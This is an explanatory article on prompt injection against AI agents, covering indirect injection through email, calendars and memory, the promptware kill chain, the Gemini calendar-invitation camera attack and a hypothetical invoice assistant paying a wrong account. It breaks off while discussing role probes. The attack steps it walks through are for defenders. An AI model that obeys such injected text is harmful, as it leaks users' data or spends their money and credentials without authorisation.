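# How prompt injection hijacks an AI agent's intent, tool calls and identity

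## What an AI agent does, and how text it reads can instruct it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the software passes to the model along with its legitimate instructions, and the model acts on that text as if it were part of the task. If the software only answers questions, the result is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer. An AI agent can do more, because it is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading their results, and those tools may send email, change files or move money. It works with credentials (passwords, access tokens, logged-in sessions) that a person or company has given it.

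An agent under attack can therefore go wrong in three ways. It may start pursuing an aim from the attacker's text, which is an intent hijack. It may make tool calls that depart from the user's task. It may also use valid credentials for a purpose that nobody who granted them authorised. How much of this a defender can see or prevent depends on how the agent is built.

### The agent loop

An agent combines a model with a harness, which is ordinary software that assembles the model's input and executes its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's computer. Agents generally follow the same pattern.

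The harness first builds a prompt from the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever supplies or operates the agent), a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes, the conversation history, and the user's new request. Software then converts the prompt into one sequence of tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model generates tokens that continue the sequence.

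Those new tokens form either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model only produces the text of the request. The harness carries it out, for example by opening a file or sending an email, then adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. In Codex, each call and its output share an identifier, so anyone reading the log can match results to calls.

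The prompt keeps growing because Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A paragraph the agent read from a file at the third call is thus still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless compaction has occurred. When the prompt nears the maximum length the model can handle, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not preserve the paragraph's content.

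The harness normally holds the credentials. When the model names a tool, the harness logs in to the mail server or the bank with whatever access the agent's owner has stored. The server receives a valid login whatever text prompted the call. The harness may also restrict some tools more than others. Codex confines its own shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, to a sandbox that limits file and network access, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

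### An ordinary run

An AI office assistant might have four tools: read_mail, search_files, send_mail and pay_invoice. A bookkeeper asks it to pay this week's approved invoices. The following calls, with fictional suppliers and sums, show what it does in an ordinary week.

| Tool | Arguments | What the harness adds to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| search_files | query: "approved invoices, 5–9 October" | A list of three: Harlow Paper, HP-2107, £1,240.00; Brightwell Cleaning, BC-381, £460.00; Oduya Couriers, OC-5519, £312.50 |
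| read_mail | folder: accounts; since: 5 October; containing: "invoice" | Three supplier emails, each with an invoice |
| search_files | query: "supplier register" | The bank account that the firm has on record for each supplier |
| pay_invoice | invoice: HP-2107; amount: 1240.00; account: Harlow Paper, as in the register | Payment confirmation |
| pay_invoice | invoice: BC-381; amount: 460.00; account: Brightwell Cleaning, as in the register | Payment confirmation |
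| pay_invoice | invoice: OC-5519; amount: 312.50; account: Oduya Couriers, as in the register | Payment confirmation |
| send_mail | to: the bookkeeper; subject: "Invoices paid"; body: the three payments, total £2,012.50 | Delivery confirmation |

After the seventh call, the model writes a short closing message and the loop ends. The bookkeeper typed one sentence of the prompt, and the rest came from the firm's standing instructions, its files, or people outside the firm who had written to the accounts mailbox.

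For the three payments, the invoice numbers and amounts come from the approved list and the accounts come from the supplier register. The emails are used only to check that each supplier has billed what the firm approved. The harness as described doesn't force the model to use its material this way. The model has the list, the register and the emails in one sequence, and it generates each payment argument from the whole sequence.

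Now suppose an attacker wrote one of the three supplier emails. The attacker needed only the address of the accounts mailbox to send it, not access to the firm's systems. The read_mail call returns it along with the other two, and from then on it is part of the prompt.

### Role tags and the order of authority

To help the model tell these texts apart, the harness labels each message in the prompt with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for those from whoever built the application, user for those from the end user, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for the output of programs. The application, not the model, sets each message's role.

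The roles are meant to be ranked by authority. In OpenAI's ranking, the fixed rules of the *Model Spec* come first, and no message can override them. System messages come next, then developer messages, user messages, and some defaults that context alone can override. Tool output and text that a user merely quotes have no authority. The model should treat instructions found there as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow that source. By this standard, the bookkeeper's request counts as an instruction and the three emails do not.

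Researchers often use a shorter version that ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work this way. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) gives a harmless example in which the system prompt requires answers in JSON, a rigid data format, but the user asks for plain text. The system prompt takes priority. Product information from a tool ranks below both, and the model may use it only where it conflicts with neither.

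A role tag records where the harness placed a text, not who wrote it. The attacker's email and the two genuine ones all arrive as tool output. The user role also mixes sources. OpenAI describes it as covering end users' input and as a catch-all for data that a developer wants the model to have. Codex, for instance, uses it for a description of the local environment, which the harness writes. If a harness pasted the week's emails into a user message, the attacker's words would carry the same tag as the bookkeeper's.

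Developers rely mostly on training to make models follow the order of priority among instructions, and the harness does not enforce it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can still give too much weight to a lower-priority request.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate text containing a command and followed the command instead. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and argued that the attack exploited a security flaw, since developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Within the week, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and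 strangers were soon making it post whatever they wanted.

These were direct injections, in which the person typing into the application is the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, a code library or an email. The attacker never touches the application, and the user is innocent and often the victim. At the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and the researchers found that instructions written on the page took effect. They also anticipated attacks on assistants that read a person's mail and send mail on that person's behalf, roughly as the office assistant above does.

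Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a direct attacker has to work on each application in turn, whereas one poisoned page can reach every user whose software retrieves it.

Some cases share features of both direct and indirect injection. A user may paste an article from a website into the conversation without noticing that it contains instructions. The instructions then arrive in a user message, as in a direct injection, but a third party wrote them. This is an indirect injection, because the classification depends on who wrote the instructions and on whose behalf the agent is working, more than on how the text entered the prompt.

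Injections are harder to identify when the user has told the agent to follow outside text. In one *Model Spec* example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, which an attacker has altered to include an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that covers this case, describing an indirect injection as outside content that influences the agent beyond the authority granted to that content. The user gave the page some authority, but permission to follow security procedures does not plausibly include permission to weaken account security. Someone still has to judge how far the permission extends, and the user's one-sentence instruction may not make that clear.

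Jailbreaking is a different attack, though Willison (2024) complained that people keep using the term "prompt injection" for it. A jailbreak is an attempt to defeat the safety restrictions built into the model, for example to obtain instructions that the model was trained not to give. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definition of prompt injection, under which the attack requires an application that joins trusted text with untrusted text.

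The 2025 edition of a widely used list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* by the security company Pillar Security. There is some logic to this grouping, because both can be analysed as failures of the order of authority when they produce behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). In a typical jailbreak the user's text overrides the system's rules, and in an indirect injection a tool's output overrides the user's instructions.

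The distinction matters when defending an agent because an injection may not need a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues note that if the injected instruction asks for something the model would do under benign conditions, getting it into the prompt may be enough. Office agents, for example, routinely forward files and make payments. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop a request that would be proper if the right person had made it.

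### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A vulnerable website builds a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types in a box, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

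Willison at first hoped for the same fix, with one field for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such fields, and injections in the data field still worked. Four days after coining the term, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. By April 2023 he had concluded that separate fields would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing language model architecture.

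In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a complete fix. A database engine processes commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Training it to favour instructions over data does not add that boundary to the underlying mechanism.

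He prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and says the sensible aim is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model.

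This argument from how the models work is not a proof, so David C says only that there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will come. The argument also applies only to the model itself, and software outside it could still restrict what a confused model can do.

Brodt and colleagues object to the analogy on other grounds. They trace SQL injection and prompt injection to the same root cause, which is that the system doesn't separate instructions from input. But SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while an agent hijacked by prompt injection can reach anything its tools and permissions allow. The agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, whereas a database gives the same result every time.

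### Attack success rate

Because of that variability, researchers report results as rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, so 12 successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 6%. Some evaluations instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one of a set number of attempts succeeds. This second figure can be much higher. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, that chance is about 18% for ten attempts and about 64% for fifty. Real attempts are seldom independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula predicts.

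An attack's success rate also depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues studied assistants that recommend products to a user, where a seller had planted instructions in the content about its own product. They counted an attack as successful only if the user explicitly authorised the choice of that product, a stricter test than whether the assistant recommended it. They calculated the success rate across all scheduled episodes, including those in which the assistant recommended nothing, and also across only those in which it recommended the seller's product. If, for example, the assistant recommended the product in 100 of 144 episodes and the user authorised it in 60, the rates would be 42% and 60%.

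Some users would have chosen the product anyway, so Wang and colleagues compared the planted instructions with neutral content. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the instructions raised authorisation by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Language models played all the users, so the authors make no claim about how often real people would give in.

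## What attackers control, what they want and the stages of an attack

An attacker who emails the accounts mailbox can get the invoice assistant to read their text, but cannot edit the firm's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request or the software that makes the payments. The damage depends on what the agent's tools can reach and how long the text stays where the agent will read it.

### The threat model

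Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write an agent's next tool call as a function of four inputs:

T_t = A(I_sys, I_u, H_{t−1}, C_t)

A is the agent, and T_t is the call it makes at step t, given as a tool's name and arguments, or nothing if the agent makes no call. I_sys is the system instruction, I_u is the user's request, H_{t−1} is the history of earlier calls and their results, and C_t is the content the agent has retrieved from outside. Just after the invoice assistant reads the mail, I_sys is the firm's standing instructions, I_u is the bookkeeper's sentence, H_{t−1} is the search already run, and C_t is the three supplier emails.

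An indirect attacker can only add text to C_t, while a direct attacker alters I_u. Ying and colleagues assume that neither can change the model, the system instruction, the tools' code or the environment the tools run in. The attacker succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised call, immediately or at a later step.

After the agent reads the attacker's text, the text moves from C_t into the history and stays in the prompt, where it can affect later steps. In the invoice run, the assistant reads the emails at its second call and makes the first payment at its fourth. By then the newest content is the supplier register, which the attacker never altered, so a filter that checked only the newest content before each payment would miss the attacker's text.

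Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, describe the attack as a search for the text most likely to produce a response that meets the attacker's objective and breaks the system's policy. The response need not be a tool call, so they count a false summary as a success, while Ying and colleagues do not. *SoK* assumes an attacker who knows what kind of application the model serves but does not know the exact wording of the system prompt and cannot see inside the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, too many to test or block one by one. Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful texts follow a fairly small number of recurring strategies, so an attacker does not have to search at random.

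### Entry channels

The attacker's text can reach the agent through anything the agent reads. The examples below come from incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues collected to describe prompt injection as malware.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, an intruder, and often anyone who can post a comment | Bing Chat, 2023 |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 |
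| Calendar | Anyone who knows the address, unless the user restricts invitations | Google Assistant, 2025 |
| Shared documents and uploaded files | The author, anyone with editing rights, and whoever supplied the file | Notion AI, 2026 |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the server that offers the tool | Agents connected to a malicious tool server, 2025 |
| Tool outputs | Whoever supplies the data the tool returns, such as a person filling in a web form | Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 |
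| Memory | The agent, which may save text it read in any other channel | ChatGPT, 2024 |
| Code repositories | Contributors, and on many public projects anyone who reports a problem | GitHub Copilot, 2025 |

Most of these channels should have no authority over the agent, according to several vendors' documents summarised by Damianakis and Psounis. The authority of a tool description depends on its source. A developer's own descriptions rank just below the provider's system prompt, but descriptions that arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, have no authority by default. The harness puts both kinds in the list of available tools, so an outside supplier's text can appear where the developer's normally does. The threat model of Ying and colleagues does not cover a supplier who also tampers with the tool itself.

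Memory is unusual because the attacker doesn't need permission to write to it. The agent reads the attacker's text elsewhere and saves some of it as a note. Unless the harness also saves the note's source, a later reader may not be able to tell that the text came from a stranger's web page.

An attacker can also put the instructions in a link. In the January 2026 Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, the instructions were in a part of the web address that fills in the user's prompt, so the victim only had to click. This fits neither definition in *AgentVisor*, because the user is innocent but the altered input is the user's request. A defender who assumes the user wrote everything in the user's message would miss the attack.

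### What attackers want, and the lethal trifecta

Different attackers want different things from the same assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) gives hypothetical examples: a spouse or employer who wants to know where someone is, a burglar who wants a window open, a marketer with something to promote, and a colleague after private documents. In the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, the most common aim is exfiltration, which means sending data to the attacker. Other aims include sending phishing messages from the victim's account, moving money and running the attacker's code.

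*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching the data and sending it out. The combination makes the theft possible but not always easy, since success rates vary with the model and the attack.

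The invoice assistant has all three. It can read the firm's files and mail, strangers can write to the mailbox, and send_mail accepts any recipient. An attacker's email could therefore lead it to send out the supplier register, with every supplier's bank details, using only the tools it normally uses.

The firm can't easily give up the files or the incoming mail, because the assistant needs both. It could restrict send_mail to the bookkeeper, the only person the assistant normally emails. This would block the obvious route but leave others. Willison counts a link offered to the user as outside communication, because its address can contain stolen data that reaches the attacker when the user clicks. Payments are another route if the harness passes the invoice field to the bank as a payment reference, because the payee can read whatever the model put there.

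A list of approved destinations also needs upkeep. In the Salesforce case, researchers found that the list still included a web domain whose registration had expired. An attacker could have bought the domain for $5 and received customer data there.

The trifecta concerns only theft of data, so a firm that has broken it still has to protect its payments separately. If the firm removed search_files and send_mail, the assistant could only read mail and pay invoices. It would have no obvious way to send out the supplier register, but an attacker's email might still cause it to pay the wrong account.

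Users can also give an agent all three capabilities without noticing. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which let an agent access private code repositories, publish proposed changes, and read public reports that anyone could file. He notes that vendors usually fixed such problems in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers.

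Memory complicates the test further. An agent might save an attacker's instruction on Monday while browsing the web, then open private files on Thursday in a conversation that includes no outside content. Neither conversation alone would appear to have all three capabilities, so the test has to cover everything the agent can reach over time, including its saved notes.

### The seven stages of the promptware kill chain

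Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" for text, images or audio that act as malware by manipulating a language model inside an application. They describe its progress as a kill chain, a term Lockheed Martin had applied to ordinary computer intrusions. A kill chain divides an intrusion into stages, so a defender who fails to stop one stage may still stop the next. The seven stages they list for promptware are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective.

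Initial access ends when the attacker's text is in the model's context. The next stage, privilege escalation, means getting the model to do something that its training or instructions would otherwise prevent. In ordinary security, the term means gaining new access rights, such as moving from a normal account to an administrator's. In prompt injection, the attacker changes only how the model uses its existing accounts and permissions, so an access log would show no new permission.

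The category is very broad. Brodt and colleagues include role-playing, overriding earlier instructions and bypassing approval steps, and they record it in 33 of their 36 cases. This fits poorly with their observation that an injection needs no jailbreak when the requested action is one the model would ordinarily take.

In a conventional intrusion, a human attacker studies the target before breaking in, but in promptware reconnaissance happens after the injection, when the injected text gets the model to list the files, tools and connected services available to it. An attacker who already knows the application can skip this stage, and only one of the 36 cases includes it.

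**Persistence** means the instructions last beyond the response in which the model first processed them. Brodt and colleagues classify it by how the instructions return to the prompt.

With retrieval-dependent persistence, the injected text stays in an email, document or calendar entry and reaches the agent whenever a search returns that item. If an attacker's email reached the accounts mailbox on 7 October, the invoice assistant would retrieve it in any search of that week's invoices, but not in a search covering only 12 October onward. The defender can remove the text by finding and deleting the email.

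With retrieval-independent persistence, the injected text is in the agent's long-term memory, which the harness adds to every conversation whatever the user asks. ChatGPT's "memories" and Gemini's "saved info" work this way. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant a memory that made ChatGPT send out data from later conversations. Deleting or blocking the page afterwards would not have stopped this, because the instructions were already in ChatGPT's memory.

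**Command and control** is remote control of the compromised agent. It requires persistence and an agent that fetches text from the internet. The agent follows a saved instruction to fetch new commands from a place the attacker can edit, so the attacker can change the attack's aim without repeating the injection.

Only two of the 36 cases achieved this through prompts alone. In October 2024, Rehberger planted a memory that made ChatGPT keep fetching commands from pages on GitHub. In Reprompt, Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server, but only while the session lasted. Brodt and colleagues count Reprompt's fetching as persistence, though elsewhere they define persistence as lasting across sessions. In either case, a complete log would show the agent returning to an outside source that the user had no reason to consult.

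Rehberger gained remote control in a more familiar way, using prompt injection to make Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and the coding agent Devin run code that installed ordinary malware. After that, his control didn't depend on what the model did. Defenders can look for the malware as they would on any other computer, but correcting the model or clearing its memory would not remove it.

**Lateral movement** is the spread of an attack beyond the place where its text first entered. The attack may stay on one device, as when a compromised agent starts another agent or opens another application, or it may reach other people. In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm that used email assistants. An email caused the assistant to include the attack text and private data from the mailbox in new messages it drafted. When the user sent those messages, the recipients' assistants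 could read the text and do the same.

The spread depended on people continuing to use email normally, and Brodt and colleagues describe its growth as sublinear, which is slower than the word "worm" may suggest. In December 2025, Rehberger presented AgentHopper, which spread between coding agents through shared code repositories. In IdentityMesh, the attack moved between applications, from a report on GitHub to the victim's Gmail.

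Attacks are harder to count when an injection spreads between agents, because an attacker may write one email and compromise many of them. The later victims receive the text from a colleague they trust, so a rule that blocks unknown senders would stop the first message but not the ones that follow.

Actions on objective are the actions the attacker wanted to carry out, such as stealing data or opening a window. If the objective is to run code, reaching it may start a conventional intrusion with its own stages.

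### The calendar invitation attack

Nassi and colleagues tested Google's Gemini-powered assistants using only their own accounts. In these assistants, a central model called the orchestrator exchanges messages with the user and divides the work among separate agents, such as those for the calendar, home devices and phone functions. Only the orchestrator may start another agent. Each agent has a private context but sends its output to the orchestrator.

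To turn on a victim's camera, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The attacker needed only the victim's email address to send it. Users could set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they responded by email. With the first setting, the invitation appeared without the user doing anything. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting, but they did not survey users. They point out that a spouse, employer or former friend may already be a known sender.

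Nothing happened until the user asked the assistant about upcoming events. The calendar agent then retrieved the invitation and passed its title to the orchestrator along with the other events. When the user thanked the assistant, the orchestrator called the agent that controls phone functions, which opened a Zoom link. The phone joined the attacker's meeting and began streaming video.

The rule that only the orchestrator may start agents did not prevent this, because the orchestrator itself started the second agent. It did so in a later turn, after the attacker's text had become part of the conversation. In *AgentVisor*'s notation, the text had moved from C_t into the history. A log of the run would show a genuine user message followed by a call to open a link, although the user had not asked for one in that message. To find the cause, an investigator would have to go back a turn and read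 the title of a calendar entry.

Brodt and colleagues count five stages here. The invitation gave initial access, and its title made the model take on a different role, which they class as privilege escalation. The invitation remained in the calendar, which they count as retrieval-dependent persistence. Opening Zoom was lateral movement on the same device, and the video was the objective. There was no reconnaissance or remote control.

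Nassi, an author of both papers, had described the same attack differently with colleagues. They classed it as automatic app invocation, in which the assistant launches another application on the victim's phone. Its first step was short-term context poisoning, which they defined as transient and designed for a single malicious action. They put attacks on Gemini's saved memory in a separate class. The invitation stays in the calendar and could take effect again, but the attack needed to work only once. The attack reached five stages if leaving an event in a calendar counts as a stage, and four if it doesn't.

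The 2025 paper lists 14 scenarios. In other demonstrations, invitations led the assistant to delete an event, turn on a boiler, open a window and send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The evidence is weaker for some of the remaining scenarios. The authors rely on an earlier blog post for disinformation planted in memory, and they present phishing and a worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out.

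They rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse. The rating combines an estimate of harm with a likelihood score based on the equipment, expertise, time, knowledge, opportunity and user involvement an attack requires. The likelihood score reflects how easy an attack is to attempt and includes no measured success rate, so "very likely" in their table does not mean that most attempts worked.

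The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google later said it had added and internally tested confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that detect injected text. In the same statement, it called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them on working products.

### What the 36 cases show

Brodt and colleagues assigned stages to 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026.

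| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025–26 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

No case reached six or seven stages. The paper counts 21 cases with at least four stages in its abstract, 15 in its introduction and 22 in its table. Counting the stages case by case also gives 22. The introduction's 15 matches the count for 2025–26 alone, which may explain the error.

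The paper concludes that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. Its cases show that longer attacks became possible, since someone had to demonstrate each later stage first. They are weaker evidence of a steady trend. Only three cases are from 2023, and the share with at least four stages rose from 58% of 12 cases in 2024 to 71% of 21 cases in 2025–26. With so few cases, a difference of that size could easily be chance, even in a random sample.

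Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, and Rehberger alone was responsible for 12 of them. Nassi co-authored three more, all with five stages. These include two of the three five-stage cases from 2024 and the only example of reconnaissance. The table therefore partly reflects what a few people chose to try. Researchers have good reason to demonstrate a stage that nobody has shown before, even if a thief could get the file without it.

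One exception came in November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent guarding a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. But Freysa was a public contest that invited people to try, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals attack ordinary agents.

The result also depends on how persistence is counted. Nine cases count as persistent because the text lay in something the application could retrieve again, such as an email or shared document. The 2023 attacks on Bing Chat do not, although a poisoned web page can also stay online and return in later searches. Leaving out these nine instances of persistence reduces the number of cases with at least four stages from 22 to 17, with none in 2023, 5 of 12 in 2024 and 12 of 21 in 2025–26. The increase remains, though the later attacks look less elaborate.

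Brodt and colleagues warn that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. They offer the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a strict classification, which seems the best use for it. A defender can use it to check whether injected text could persist in an agent, be updated with new instructions or reach another system. But the number of stages is a poor measure of harm. The Freysa theft and the attack that installed malware through Devin both took three stages.

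### How OWASP's agentic risks fit the stages

Many security teams will first encounter these problems in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), released on 10 December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The list names types of risk but does not put them in the order they occur.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the list's first three entries, which cover the main ways an injected agent goes wrong. In agent goal hijack, malicious content changes the agent's objectives or decisions. Tool misuse and exploitation is the harmful use of legitimate tools, whether because of poisoned input, an ambiguous prompt or excessive permissions. Identity and privilege abuse is the unintended reuse, escalation or leaking of credentials or access that the agent has inherited.

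| OWASP risk | Closest stages | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Initial access and privilege escalation | The orchestrator adopts an aim from the invitation's title |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Any later stage that involves a tool call | The phone agent opens the Zoom link |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Lateral movement and actions on objective | The assistant uses phone permissions that the user granted for other purposes |

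The kill chain and OWASP use the word "privilege" differently. In the kill chain, privilege escalation happens inside the model and belongs with goal hijack. OWASP's identity and privilege abuse concerns credentials and access, which are usually involved later in an attack. A team that matched the two by name would look for changes in access rights at a stage where there may be none.

OWASP's categories also include failures that no attacker caused. An agent that deletes the wrong folder after a vague request has misused a tool, but no kill chain led to the error. The list has no separate entry for reconnaissance or remote control. Persistence corresponds most closely to the sixth entry, memory and context poisoning. Spread overlaps with the seventh and eighth entries. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) describes these as forged messages between agents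 and false signals that cascade through automated systems.

One event can fall under all three leading entries. Suppose an attacker's email leads the invoice assistant to pay Harlow Paper's £1,240 into a different account. The assistant took a goal from the email, which is goal hijack. It called pay_invoice with an account that doesn't match the supplier register, which is tool misuse. It also used the firm's valid bank login for a payment nobody at the firm authorised, which is identity abuse. The harness's log may contain only one payment call, and the bank would see a correct login and an ordinary sum.

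## Intent hijack, when text in a document becomes the agent's goal

An intent hijack occurs when an agent starts to pursue an aim that came from untrusted content. If the invoice assistant pays Harlow Paper's £1,240 into a stranger's account, its intent was hijacked only if it followed an order in the attacker's email. The bank's record shows where the money went, but not whether the assistant followed such an order or had the wrong account details.

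"Aim" here means the outcome the agent is working towards, as far as an investigator can tell from its tool calls and any reasoning the harness logged. An agent can have an aim in this sense whether or not language models have intentions the way people do.

### A counterfactual test

An aim came from untrusted content if the agent would not have pursued it without that content. For example, the assistant might pay the invoices and also email the supplier register to an outside address. If it would not have sent the register without the attacker's email, that aim came from the attacker's email.

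Taken literally, this test also flags text that only supplies facts. If a genuine invoice went missing, the assistant might stop and ask the bookkeeper what to do, so the invoice changes its behaviour too. A better comparison replaces the suspect text with neutral text that states the same facts. Wang and colleagues did this by comparing a seller's planted instructions with neutral content, keeping the task, the user's profile and the product facts the same.

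A single comparison proves little, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If the assistant emails an outside address in 60 of 100 runs with the suspect text and in none of 100 runs with neutral text, the suspect text is almost certainly responsible. If it also sent the email in 50 of the neutral runs, the suspect text would account for only about ten of the 60 emails, assuming it never prevented one, and nobody could tell which ten. Defenders can also detect injections this way, by rerunning an agent without the suspect text.

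The test must also account for permission. If a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in a shared document, the agent would not have those aims without the document, but this is not a hijack. An intent hijack therefore occurs when an agent pursues an aim that it would not have pursued given the same facts in neutral text, and nobody with authority allowed the content to set that aim.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, separately classes attacks where the user's own request gives authority to the retrieved content, because obeying that content is arguably correct. This applied to 36 of the 180 cases the paper used from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks.

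### Replacing, adding to and altering the user's task

The invoice assistant could respond to a supplier's email in several ways.

| What the email contains | What the assistant does | Intent hijack? |
|---|---|---|
| A due date of 20 October | Pays the approved invoice before that date | No. The bookkeeper wanted it paid, and the email supplied a fact |
| An instruction to send out the supplier register instead of paying | Sends the register and pays nobody | Yes. A new aim replaces the task |
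| An instruction to send out the register after paying | Makes the three payments, then sends the register | Yes. A new aim runs alongside the task |
| An instruction to pay Harlow Paper twice | Pays £1,240 twice | Yes. The email alters what the bookkeeper asked for |

A replaced task is probably the easiest for the bookkeeper to notice, since the invoices remain unpaid. When the attacker adds a task, the bookkeeper still gets the expected result. In an example from *MobileProbe* (2026), a security evaluation of agents that operate phone apps, a user asked the agent to confirm a meeting by email. A passage in an email claimed that the sender's number had changed and asked for a text message as well. When the attack succeeded, the agent replied by email and also texted the meeting time to the attacker's number, which looked like part of the job.

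Whether text in a document has altered the user's task depends on what the user left open. In another *MobileProbe* case, the user asked for one set of temporary tattoos, and a promotional message in the product description led the agent to order two. The user had specified the quantity, so the goal of buying a second set came from the seller. If the user had asked for enough tattoos for a children's party, a truthful note about how many were in each set could have been a legitimate reason to order two.

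A request for a recommendation leaves the agent much more to decide. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the seller's text directed the agent to keep the focus on one product, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next steps. The seller knew nothing about the user, but the agent filled in private details that it could legitimately access. The resulting advice could be relevant, accurate and within the agent's permissions, so the user might find nothing wrong with it.

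A product description can still be an intent hijack when the seller has permission to publish it, because that permission covers supplying facts about the product, not directing the buyer's agent. Comparing the description with neutral text over many runs can show its effect on the agent, but someone still has to read the description and judge whether it directs the agent or is only enthusiastic marketing.

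### Role confusion and role probes

A model can take a goal from an email even though the harness labels the email as tool output, which should have no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds and much less from its role tag. If so, a command that sounds like a user's request would carry a user's authority wherever the harness placed it.

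Alternatively, the model might represent the email correctly as tool output and comply anyway. The agent's behaviour would look the same under both explanations, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

They trained role probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a token's activations the probability that the token sits inside each kind of role tag. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could have learned that questions usually come from users, without learning anything about tags. To prevent this, they took 250 passages of non-conversational text and made five versions of each, wrapped in system, user, assistant, tool or reasoning tags. Reasoning here means the working text the model produces before answering. Since the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only from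 the effect of the tags.

Ye and colleagues call the probabilities assigned to the user and tool roles "Userness" and "Toolness". They applied the probes to 200 real conversations, first with the correct tags and then with the whole conversation wrapped in tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. If tags determined how the model represents a text, Userness should have fallen to about zero in the second version.

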